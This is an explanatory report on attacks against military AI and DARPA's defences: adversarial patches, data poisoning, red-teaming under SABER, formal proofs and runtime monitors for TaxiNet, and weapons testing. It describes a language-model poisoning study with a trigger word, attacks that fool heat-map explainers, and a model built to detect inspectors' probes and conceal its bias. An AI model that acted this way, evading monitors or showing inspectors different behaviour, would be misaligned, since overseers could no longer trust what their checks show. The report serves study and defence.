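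An attacker can rarely alter the pixels inside an enemy's camera but can put a *physical patch*, such as a printed sticker, where the camera will see it. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek of DARPA gave the example of a sticker that makes software miss a tank or classify it as a school bus.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger word. DARPA suggests a military version, in which an attacker breaks into a data store and poisons the images used to retrain a vehicle. The vehicle then drives badly in one kind of terrain but still does well on test ranges, so its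 owners' usual trials would not reveal the problem.

### How much an attacker has to know

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, a research organisation, measured what an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small network that classified 73% of ordinary images correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker without access to the network had to build a substitute, design the attack on it, and hope that the attack also worked on the original.

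| What the attacker knows | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the network's design nor its training data | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The design and the training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |

The network chose among ten categories, so random guessing would score 10%. Secrecy helped, but an attacker who knew nothing still caused most of the damage. Blurring the attacker's own training images, to imitate a different sensor, raised the network's accuracy under attack only from 18% to 20%. However, the test used one small network and let the attacker edit images directly, so the figures are better evidence of how much information helps an attacker than of the danger to a real drone.

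An attacker may also be able to copy a model by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. In September 2026, a contractor and West Point's robotics centre announced that they were building a tool to test how well models resist this kind of theft, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool*.

### GARD and the search for a general defence

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. Earlier defences had protected models against particular attacks but failed against others, according to DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). GARD's teams were to find defences that worked against many kinds of attack, first on images and later on video, audio and combinations of sensors. Hava Siegelmann, GARD's manager at the time, wanted machine learning to be "incapable of being deceived".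 She compared the defence she had in mind to an immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one.

The programme also produced free tools for testing. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside GARD, gives developers a library of standard attacks and defences. Armory lets a separate test group run a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. The APRICOT dataset contains photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Each patch is meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, according to *APRICOT* (2019). *Segment and Complete* (2021) used the photographs to test a method of finding and removing patches, and reports that the dataset has 1,011 images of 60 patches.

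Sixty known patches are useful for comparing defences, but an opponent who has studied a defence can print a new patch designed to beat it. Researchers call an attack designed with this knowledge an *adaptive attack*. For example, a defence that blurs every image to wash out faint noise may defeat all the old attacks, but an attacker who knows about the blurring can calculate a pattern that survives it.

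*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that every proposed defence should be tested against such an attack, and recommends counting the best attack on each image. If one attack fools a model on 30 of 100 images and a second fools it on 30 others, a tester who reports only one attack will claim 70% accuracy. But an opponent can use whichever attack works on each image, which reduces the model's accuracy to 40%.

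Developers often test their own defences inadequately. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined the papers and code for thirteen published defences, looking for possible weaknesses in each. Attacks aimed at those weaknesses got past all thirteen defences, although the developers had tested each one. The study concludes that the developers' tests were too weak to show that the underlying ideas worked, not that the ideas are worthless.

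GARD's researchers ran into the same problem. According to DARPA (2021), developers often believed that a defence would stop a range of attacks, then found that it failed against minor variations. Google Research therefore built a set of "test dummies", defences with known faults, so that people could practise finding them. Bruce Draper, a later manager of the programme, told the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* podcast that he didn't think any single defence could be perfect forever. His goal was more modest than Siegelmann's: he hoped that shared tools would get each new defence to users quickly.

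DARPA planned to wind down GARD in fiscal year 2024 and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek said at an online event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", DefenseScoop reported. But the best defence available may still fail often, and his reported remarks included no failure rates. The programme's clearest contribution was to testing, and officers buying a system can now ask whether anyone attacked it with full knowledge of its defences.

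### SABER's standing red team

GARD's researchers mostly worked on models. SABER, which DARPA opened to proposals in March 2025, is about attacking whole vehicles and drones. DARPA wants a permanent red team that can assess systems likely to enter service within one to three years.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise AI red teams for concentrating on models and overlooking the systems and people around them. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, made a similar point in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. As well as attacking the model directly, an enemy could interfere with its surroundings, its sensors, its data links or the computers that retrain it.

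The red team may therefore combine several methods. It might break into a computer to steal the model's weights, use them to design a patch, print the patch on glare-resistant material and place it beside a track. It might also use radio or other emissions to corrupt what a sensor records. But DARPA's 2025 solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, requires the attack to work through the AI. The team may alter the model so that the vehicle steers badly, but may not take over the steering directly.

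SABER covers *discriminative* models, which interpret data, for example by detecting a person or labelling ground as rock or grass. DARPA left out models that generate text or images because it expects discriminative models to be widespread in military systems sooner. This choice also fills a gap because, according to Bastian, industry's red teams have concentrated on generative AI.

The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The team uses only existing tools in month one, to set a baseline, and adds newly developed ones after that. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) for bidders adds that the team will get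 different amounts of information about its targets, from full access to almost none. One bidder assumed in a question that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and DARPA did not correct the assumption.

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

Effectiveness = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the *θ*s are weights. DARPA wants the score to be 40% above the baseline by month nine.

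A score can improve without the attack doing more damage. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. In month one, the team slows the vehicle to 80% of its normal speed, and *T* and *C* are both 0.6, which gives a score of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. The team could reach its target of a 40% higher score, which is 2, either by slowing the vehicle to 40% of its normal speed or by carrying out the original, weak attack in a third of the time and at a third of the cost. Cheap attacks matter because an enemy can repeat them, but a commander would need to see *P* separately.

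The comparison with month one is also imperfect because some of the improvement by month nine will come from the months the team has spent studying the same vehicle, rather than from the new tools. DARPA could separate the two effects by giving a second team the same practice with only the old tools.

The red team may also fail to break a system. Suppose officials think a drone has an 80% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each red-team experiment has a 30% chance of finding such a flaw. If the flaw exists, the chance of missing it in four experiments is 0.7⁴, or 24%. After four failed attempts, the officials should still put the chance of a flaw at about 49%. This assumes the experiments are independent, and a team that keeps making the same wrong guess will learn less from each new attempt.

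SABER seems to be at an early stage. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and more awards may follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the 24-month schedule began that month, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027. DARPA had announced no results by early October 2026. Detailed results may never be published, because participants in the exercises need security clearances and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

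### Would these attacks work on a battlefield?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a lot about the AI system and get a pattern in front of its sensors, when a simpler method of hiding might be cheaper and work better. An army can also combine sensors. In the RAND scenario, one side searches for a valuable target with cameras, imaging radar and radio intercepts. If an attacker could fool each of these 60% of the time, independently, he would fool all three only 22% of the time. A sticker also does nothing to hide a radio signal. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that many academic attacks may fail in practice, and finds that ordinary hacking of the AI's software and data is often more practical for an attacker who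 can gain access.

Tests on cars provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed, altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving, although the attackers had no access to its model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports a larger test of commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

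One likely reason is that many of these systems remember a sign once they have detected it. To hide a sign, an attacker then has to fool the camera in every frame. If he has an independent 90% chance of success in each frame, he will hide the sign for 20 frames in a row only about 12% of the time. But memory helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign, because a single mistaken detection may be enough.

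The RAND result covers hiding from detectors but not decoys, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work. They did note that false alarms could overwhelm the people who check each detection. Even if an army's detectors are hard to hide from, it may still be easy to make them report large numbers of trucks that aren't there.

DARPA accepts that most demonstrations gave the attacker unrealistic control over the model's inputs, but says nobody has tested the attacks properly in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". The SABER solicitation treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks could do. That assumption is reasonable for a single patch, because glare, distance and movement can only make it less reliable. The assumption is less safe when an enemy combines a patch with a stolen model and a corrupted sensor, since few researchers have studied such combinations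 even in the laboratory.

### Explanations as evidence and as targets

An explanation of a model's output can show a red team where to attack. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps to examine an image classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. The maps highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

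Developers of a military system could use the same method to find and remove such a cue before an enemy exploits it. An enemy who obtained the heat maps could also use them to find the cue, so a contractor should protect them as carefully as the model.

Explanations might also help people recognise an attack. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* warns that deliberate interference can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction, which could lead a government to blame the wrong cause or the wrong country. If a detector reports a tank and the heat map shows only a small bright square on a wall, an analyst has good reason to suspect an adversarial patch. Noticing an attack quickly matters because, as Zhang and colleagues note, engineers can often easily update a model against one known attack. The update doesn't remove the underlying weakness,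 though, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) warns that AI systems often contain flaws that nobody can patch.

A capable attacker can also manipulate the explanation. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020) showed that researchers could alter an image so that a network misclassified it while the heat map still looked normal. An operator who checked the map for tampering would be falsely reassured and might accept the wrong answer more readily than without the map.

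The builder of a model can also deceive the people inspecting it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on two popular tools that explain a model by altering its inputs and recording how its outputs change. The researchers built a model that judged real defendants by race. The altered inputs didn't look much like real cases, so the researchers could program the model to detect them and use an irrelevant column of data to answer them. The tools then identified that column as the reason for the model's decisions. A supplier could hide a fault from a military inspector in the same way, so there is good reason to test models on realistic inputs and also inspect their code and training data.

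SABER's exercises could show whether explanations help a person catch an attack, since DARPA told bidders that the red team's score would take account of decisions by a human on the loop. But DARPA also told them it was not interested in defence, and it has announced no plan to compare operators who see explanations with operators who don't.

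## Proofs, monitors and built-in reasoning

When a red team fails to break a model, a better attack may still exist. A proof can rule out every attack of a stated kind because it covers a whole set of inputs, including those nobody thought to try. DARPA has funded such proofs, software that takes over when a learned component goes wrong, and systems that reason by logical rules.

### Proving a property of a network

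To prove a property of a neural network *f*, an engineer chooses a set of inputs *X* and a set of safe outputs *S*, and shows that

*f*(*x*) is in *S* for every *x* in *X*

The simplest method passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values. For example, a neuron might receive the brightness of two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and compute max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂). The pixels are normally 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is smallest when *x*₁ is smallest and *x*₂ is largest, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is largest when *x*₁ is largest and *x*₂ is smallest, which gives 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If any output below 1.5 is safe, these two calculations prove the neuron safe against all of the infinitely many changes the attacker could make.

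The proof covers only the stated set. An attacker who could raise the first pixel to 0.9 could push the output to 1.7, and the proof provides no way to detect this.

In a network with many layers, the ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two neurons pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A method that records only the two ranges has to allow for 1 − 0 and 0 − 1, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. The extra width can build up until the final range includes unsafe outputs that the network could never produce, and the proof fails even though the network is safe.

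Exact methods avoid the slack by treating each neuron's two states, on and off (zero output), as separate cases. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is simple arithmetic that software can check completely. But *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, or 4.3 billion for 32 neurons. Verification tools can discard many patterns early, but they still can't handle large networks. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a network with 32 such neurons that steers a simulated aircraft along a runway. Its designers shrank the camera images to 8 by 16 pixels (128 in total), partly so that a verification tool would run faster. Boeing's network for the same job uses colour images of 360 by 200 pixels (72,000 in total).

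It is also hard to specify which images belong in *X*. A formula can easily describe every image within 0.1 of a given photograph, but not every image a camera might take of a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) set out to prove that an aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre, using a second network to generate the runway images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues point out that this approach lacks a proof that the generated images properly represent the real ones.

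### A monitor for a taxiing aircraft

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme looked for ways to make vehicles safe when some of their parts relied on machine learning. By January 2020 its teams had tried their methods on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). Boeing supplied TaxiNet, an experimental network that uses a camera on the right wing to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it is pointing. Ordinary software then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

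In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in more than 4,000 simulated runs with random weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and then stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft always succeeded, so the fault was in the network. TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons because the aircraft's own shadow spoiled the estimates, which the researchers discovered by switching off shadows in the simulator.

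Retraining on more varied images greatly improved the results. The best version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but this retraining did not fix a failure that occurred where another runway crossed.

An aircraft can use an imperfect network more safely if something else can take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, which has a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a run-time monitor that chooses between them. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, applied it to TaxiNet:

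1. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and the steering software follows the centreline.
2. The monitor uses other information, such as the weather and the time of day, to predict whether the aircraft will soon stray too far.
3. If so, the monitor hands control to the safe controller, which could stop the aircraft or call for a person.
4. When conditions improve, the monitor hands control back to TaxiNet.

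The researchers used 500 simulations to train the monitor, a decision tree that an engineer can read. The first version raised the alarm mainly on clear afternoons, so the training had picked up the shadow problem without the researchers specifying it. But in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet, where skid marks covered the centreline. This version had no information about skid marks. A second version, which did, switched to the backup controller after ten time steps on a marked stretch, and the backup steered the aircraft back to the centre.

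Torfah and colleagues give example runs rather than a failure rate, and their backup was a simple program that imitated human control. They trained the monitor to accept more false alarms so that it would miss fewer dangers. Even so, the first version shows that a learned monitor can share the weakness of the network it watches, because it may miss any danger that its designers left out of its training data.

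*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace monitor that checks the aircraft's position directly. It uses satellite navigation, conventional image processing or inertial sensors, whichever seems most reliable at the time. The monitor doesn't have to identify why TaxiNet is wrong, and it can be less precise than TaxiNet because it only has to detect when the aircraft is nearing the edge. It can command the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt.

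Slowing down reduces the safety margin the aircraft needs. Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second has turned 10 degrees away from the centreline. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it rolls 17.5 metres and drifts 3 metres sideways before it stops. At half the speed, it drifts only 1 metre, so the monitor can trigger a halt later.

In one demonstration, the Collins team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The team also used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and chooses the response. They proved that this software is correct, but the proof does not cover TaxiNet or the sensors. Cofer's slides do not show whether engineers can always make the monitor and backup simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing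 they probably can, but a monitor that had to determine whether a target was a civilian might need a network as complicated as the one it monitors.

DARPA reports that in a live test the assurance software detected an obstacle and steered a small aircraft around it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. DARPA does not say how many trials there were or how many failed. For the ground vehicle, a team from HRL Laboratories combined computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model with a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle departed from the model. This is a sensible way to handle a proof's assumptions, since the monitor can warn when they stop being true.

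### How much the monitors catch

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, measured how often a monitor for TaxiNet missed danger. DARPA partly funded their work through Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a programme on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules.

Researchers used a simulator to find every starting position, on a fine grid, from which the TaxiNet neural network would take the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds. They did this for 12 combinations of airport, time and weather, then trained a second network to recognise camera images from the dangerous positions. In tests at a new time of day, and at two airports not in the training data, the second network flagged 90% to 97% of dangerous images, and its overall accuracy was 90% to 98%.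 San Francisco, one of the new airports, had the lowest scores.

A monitor that misses one dangerous image in ten may catch the next one, but successive images look much alike, so it may miss several in a row. Extending the method also takes much more computation. Three numbers describe the aircraft's position and heading, and with 101 values for each, the grid has about a million points. A fourth number, such as speed, would raise that to 104 million. Because the monitor is a neural network with no logical rules, these results provide little evidence about ANSR's central idea.

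Păsăreanu and colleagues did get a formal result, using a different approach. They replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often the network confused one position or heading with another on 11,108 images. A program called a model checker could then calculate the probability that an aircraft with those error rates would leave the taxiway. They also added a guard that rejects an image if the activity inside TaxiNet matches a pattern linked to errors. The system then tries another image, and aborts after several rejections in a row.

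The guard accepted 9,125 images. On these, TaxiNet chose the right heading from three categories 76% of the time, up from 70% on all images, and the right position from five categories 65.8% of the time, up from 62.4%. The published counts imply that the guard rejected 34% of the images with wrong headings and 11% of those with right ones, though some of the rejected images with the right heading may have had the wrong position. The guard therefore had some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted two-thirds of the wrong headings.

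The calculated probability of leaving the taxiway is exact only for the model, which assumes that images in service come from the same distribution as the 11,108 images and that rejections are independent. If they were independent, a guard that rejects 17.9% of images would reject three in a row only about once in 174 attempts. In fog, one bad image would probably follow another, making consecutive rejections more likely.

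### Guarantees for models with many uses

A taxiing network does one task, so failure is fairly easy to define. DARPA's AI Quantified programme (AIQ) covers generative AI, such as chatbots, which people use for tasks that nobody can list in advance. DARPA (2024) asked for research that would allow mathematical guarantees about such models. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* sets out to test the hypothesis that mathematics, with better measurement and modelling, can show what a model can do, when it will do it and why.

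Developers currently test these models with quizzes. Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions chosen at random from a large bank. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence that its accuracy on the whole bank is between 85.7% and 94.3%. But that range doesn't apply to other questions, or even to the same questions in different words. DARPA notes that a small change in wording can completely change a chatbot's answer.

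To extend the guarantee to new questions, researchers would have to assume something about how those questions relate to old ones, and the guarantee would be only as good as that assumption. In December 2025, Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* announced a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework for AIQ and run the tests.

### CLARA: logic inside the model

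DARPA launched CLARA in February 2026 as an alternative to the "tack-on" approach, in which companies attach pieces of logical reasoning to a large language model or other learned model. An attached checker can reject a bad answer, but it can't verify the steps that produced it. DARPA asks CLARA teams to build logical reasoning into the learned model itself, so that software can prove each conclusion from stated rules and facts.

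Grosof cites DeepProbLog, an existing system that trains a neural network and rules together. In a standard demonstration, it learns to read handwritten digits from pairs of pictures labelled only with their sum. Suppose the network gives an 80% chance that the first digit is a 3 and a 20% chance that it is an 8. For the second digit, it gives 90% to 5 and 10% to 6. The rule for addition then gives a sum of 8 a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If the correct sum is 8, only 3 and 5 fit of these candidates, so training makes the network more confident in both.

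The system can also give a proof of its answer: the first digit is 3, the second is 5, and 3 + 5 = 8. But if the system misread an 8 as the first 3, the answer is wrong even though the logic is valid. Proofs can remove such a system's reasoning errors but not its perception errors.

Grosof's military example is a rule against attacking a target that is too close to a school bus. If the rule is only in an attached checker, the model may keep proposing forbidden targets, whereas a model with the rule built in can search for lawful ones from the start. Both designs depend on recognising the bus correctly. Turek describes a sticker that makes software classify a tank as a school bus. Under Grosof's rule, the sticker would do more harm, because it would protect anything near the tank as well as the tank itself.

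Keeping safeguards separate can also be useful. Collins Aerospace could prove its switching software correct because it was small and separate from TaxiNet, and the same monitor could work with a replacement network. Built-in rules may prevent more bad proposals, but an independent monitor would still help if the combined system had a fault.

A second difficulty is that logical reasoning can take far too long. A system would need 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, a number with 181 digits, to describe every combination of 600 yes-or-no facts. If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440. CLARA's teams are supposed to use such structure to keep computing time from growing exponentially with the size of the problem, first when the system answers questions and, in phase 2, also when it trains. However, the groups have to be nearly independent, and a single jammer could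 affect sensors in several of them.

In phase 2, teams must also show that their systems need less training data than existing ones, partly because users can enter knowledge as rules. Phase 1 is scheduled to end in September 2027, so most of the evidence on whether these systems work is still to come.

### From helping a user to checking a proof

In the Explainable AI programme, an explanation was an account that helped a person understand a model, whereas in CLARA it is a chain of logic from facts and rules to a conclusion. Software can check the chain line by line. Grosof wants non-logicians, such as compliance officers, to be able to follow it and correct the rules.

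The change solves one of the earlier programme's problems, that a heat map may misrepresent what a network computed. A proof that the system actually used to reach its answer is faithful by construction. This is close to Rudin's case for building readable models rather than explaining opaque ones. But the proof explains only the logical part of the system's reasoning. "The first digit is 3" is a premise in the proof, and the proof doesn't show how the neural network arrived at it.

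A faithful proof may also be too long to be useful. CLARA limits what Grosof calls "unfolding expansion" to ten, which presumably means that opening one step reveals at most ten smaller ones. Each screen would then be readable, but the third level down could contain 1,000 steps. CLARA's metrics cover proofs, errors, computing time and training data, but not whether users make better decisions after seeing a proof. Testing that would still require experiments like those in the Explainable AI programme.

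AI Forge, a newer effort, includes research on the neural part. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, announced it on 1 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists three subjects: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, and AI control means keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves. The government's AI Action Plan had called for a DARPA-led programme on the same three subjects. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies. NSF planned for a nonprofit to run the forum from summer 2026.

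One aim of AI Forge is AI that its operators can understand. Interpretability could help by supplying reasons for the premises that CLARA's proofs take from the network, such as "this is a school bus". But an operator may not be able to use an engineer's discovery about a model's internal workings as an explanation.

### Can anyone specify good conduct in combat?

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and nobody can write a complete specification of lawful or sensible conduct in combat. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it gives no formula for "excessive". It also protects people who are surrendering. A programmer could list white flags, raised hands and dropped weapons as signs of surrender and still leave out a wounded man who can't lift his arms.

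Torfah and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in civilian systems. The requirements are usually easy to write down, but engineers don't fully know the conditions under which a learned component will meet them. AI is also most useful for tasks such as perception, where correct behaviour is hard to define formally. Grosof reports that in a 2015 pilot, rules for a banking regulation made compliance checks about 1,000 times faster and produced about a hundredth of the false alarms, but banks had a written regulation to start from.

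A specification can still be useful when it is incomplete. An engineer who can't define a good attack can specify that a drone must never leave a certain area. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a flight-control network with a filter that enforces such limits. If a command would break a boundary or risk a collision, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe command. A human pilot also stands ready to take over, like the safety pilots on the X-62A.

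Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that their method prevents collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The software checks the backup controller's plans during the flight instead of verifying the controller beforehand. It accepts a new command only if the aircraft will still have a safe plan to fall back on, and otherwise follows the last plan that passed. The guarantee depends on knowing how the aircraft can move, which is easier for friendly aircraft than for enemy ones.

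Limits become harder to guarantee as they depend more on perception and judgement.

| Limit | What the software has to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a fixed area | Its own position | An enemy may jam or fake satellite navigation |
| Keep a minimum distance from other aircraft | Where they are and how they can move | An enemy pilot may not move as the proof assumes |
| Don't attack near a school bus | What is in the scene | The network may miss the bus, or report one that isn't there |
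| Don't cause excessive harm to civilians | The likely harm and the military value of the target | Nobody has an exact definition of "excessive" |

The first two limits are worth proving, since a drone that can't leave its area can't attack a town outside it. But the proof wouldn't protect civilians inside the area, and a commander who heard only that the drone was "provably safe" might not realise that.

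The safe backup is also harder to design for combat. An aircraft on a runway can usually stop, but a fighter in the air has to keep moving, and flying straight and level during a fight makes it an easy target. Designers would have to specify a safe action for each stage of a mission, and for some stages there may not be one.

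## Fielded systems, audits and official rules

A military service can field a weapon without a proof of how it will behave, and even before finishing operational tests. One example is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which began at DARPA. American aircraft now carry it, and several years of its test reports are public.

### A missile that finds its own target

The US Pacific Fleet stated an urgent need for an air-launched anti-ship missile in 2008, and the Navy built on DARPA's work to meet that need quickly. This account comes from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees weapons tests independently of the services. It fits GAO's finding that demand for a technology is one of the most important factors in moving it out of DARPA.

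The crew decides whether to fire and at what, and the missile then has to find the target with its own sensors. Navy Times (2021) gives its range as about 300 nautical miles. At an assumed speed of 500 knots, a missile fired from that distance takes 36 minutes to arrive. By then, a ship sailing at 30 knots could be anywhere within 18 nautical miles of where the crew last saw it, an area of about 1,000 square nautical miles that may contain other ships.

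Under the Pentagon's definition, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can choose "specific target groups" as well as single targets. One of its examples is a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. So a missile that picks one ship from a flotilla the crew has chosen still counts as semi-autonomous.

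The definition is less clear if the group breaks up. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered for cover, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible for an unlawful strike. Ships could also scatter during a missile's 36-minute flight.

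LRASM's early tests had mixed results. DOT&E listed five test events in fiscal year 2018 in which missiles launched from a B-1B bomber successfully engaged a moving ship target, but it called the year's limited testing only partially successful. Its next report mentioned two hardware failures, which the programme office had dealt with. According to Navy Times, the 2020 report cited "multiple hardware and software failures". In *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, DOT&E asked the Navy to test the next version, LRASM 1.1, under all the conditions it expected in combat.

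In its report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E said that LRASM 1.1 could hit its target in "benign conditions", but that it still had too little data to judge whether the missile would be effective in combat. The Pacific Fleet had stated its need 16 years earlier. The Navy had put earlier missiles into service after shorter "quick reaction assessments", at least one of which is classified.

These reports don't give a failure rate. A rate of up to 45% would be plausible even after five successful shots in a row, and LRASM's record includes failures. A hit in benign conditions is also weak evidence of how well the missile would tell a warship from a merchant ship while an enemy was jamming it and launching decoys.

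Each test flight can use up a missile, so the Navy also relies on simulation. In 2018 DOT&E warned that the Navy might fail to show that its simulation was accurate enough to use as evidence. According to DOT&E, the Navy flew two tests in August and September 2022 partly to collect data for checking the simulation. Engineers on the X-62A also used flight data to check their own simulation.

### Jammers and uncrewed aircraft

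The public record does not show whether the adaptive jammers from BLADE and ARC entered service. Contractors have described learning software for Navy aircraft, but those descriptions are not test results.

The closest public evidence from DARPA for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft drones is still the test flights with safety pilots aboard. There is no published failure rate for the drones' autonomy. GAO argues in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon could deliver weapons faster if it required mature technologies first. That requirement is harder to apply to software that learns, because a retrained agent may behave differently from the one that passed the tests.

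How much a drone does on its own also depends on its operators' orders. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

Results from this kind of supervised use can make the software look safer than it is. Suppose the software proposes a wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 attacks and operators reject 80% of those wrong proposals. Then 4 attacks in 1,000 will go wrong. If the military stops requiring approval, 20 in 1,000 will go wrong with the same software.

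The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so both statements can be true.

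### Fewer testers

DOT&E would normally notice if a system had been tested only in easy conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractors' support within a week. The number of authorised posts had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

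Not all of the 126 posts were filled before the order, when the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The average load still rose by about a fifth, from about 3.2 programmes per civilian before the cuts to 3.8 after.

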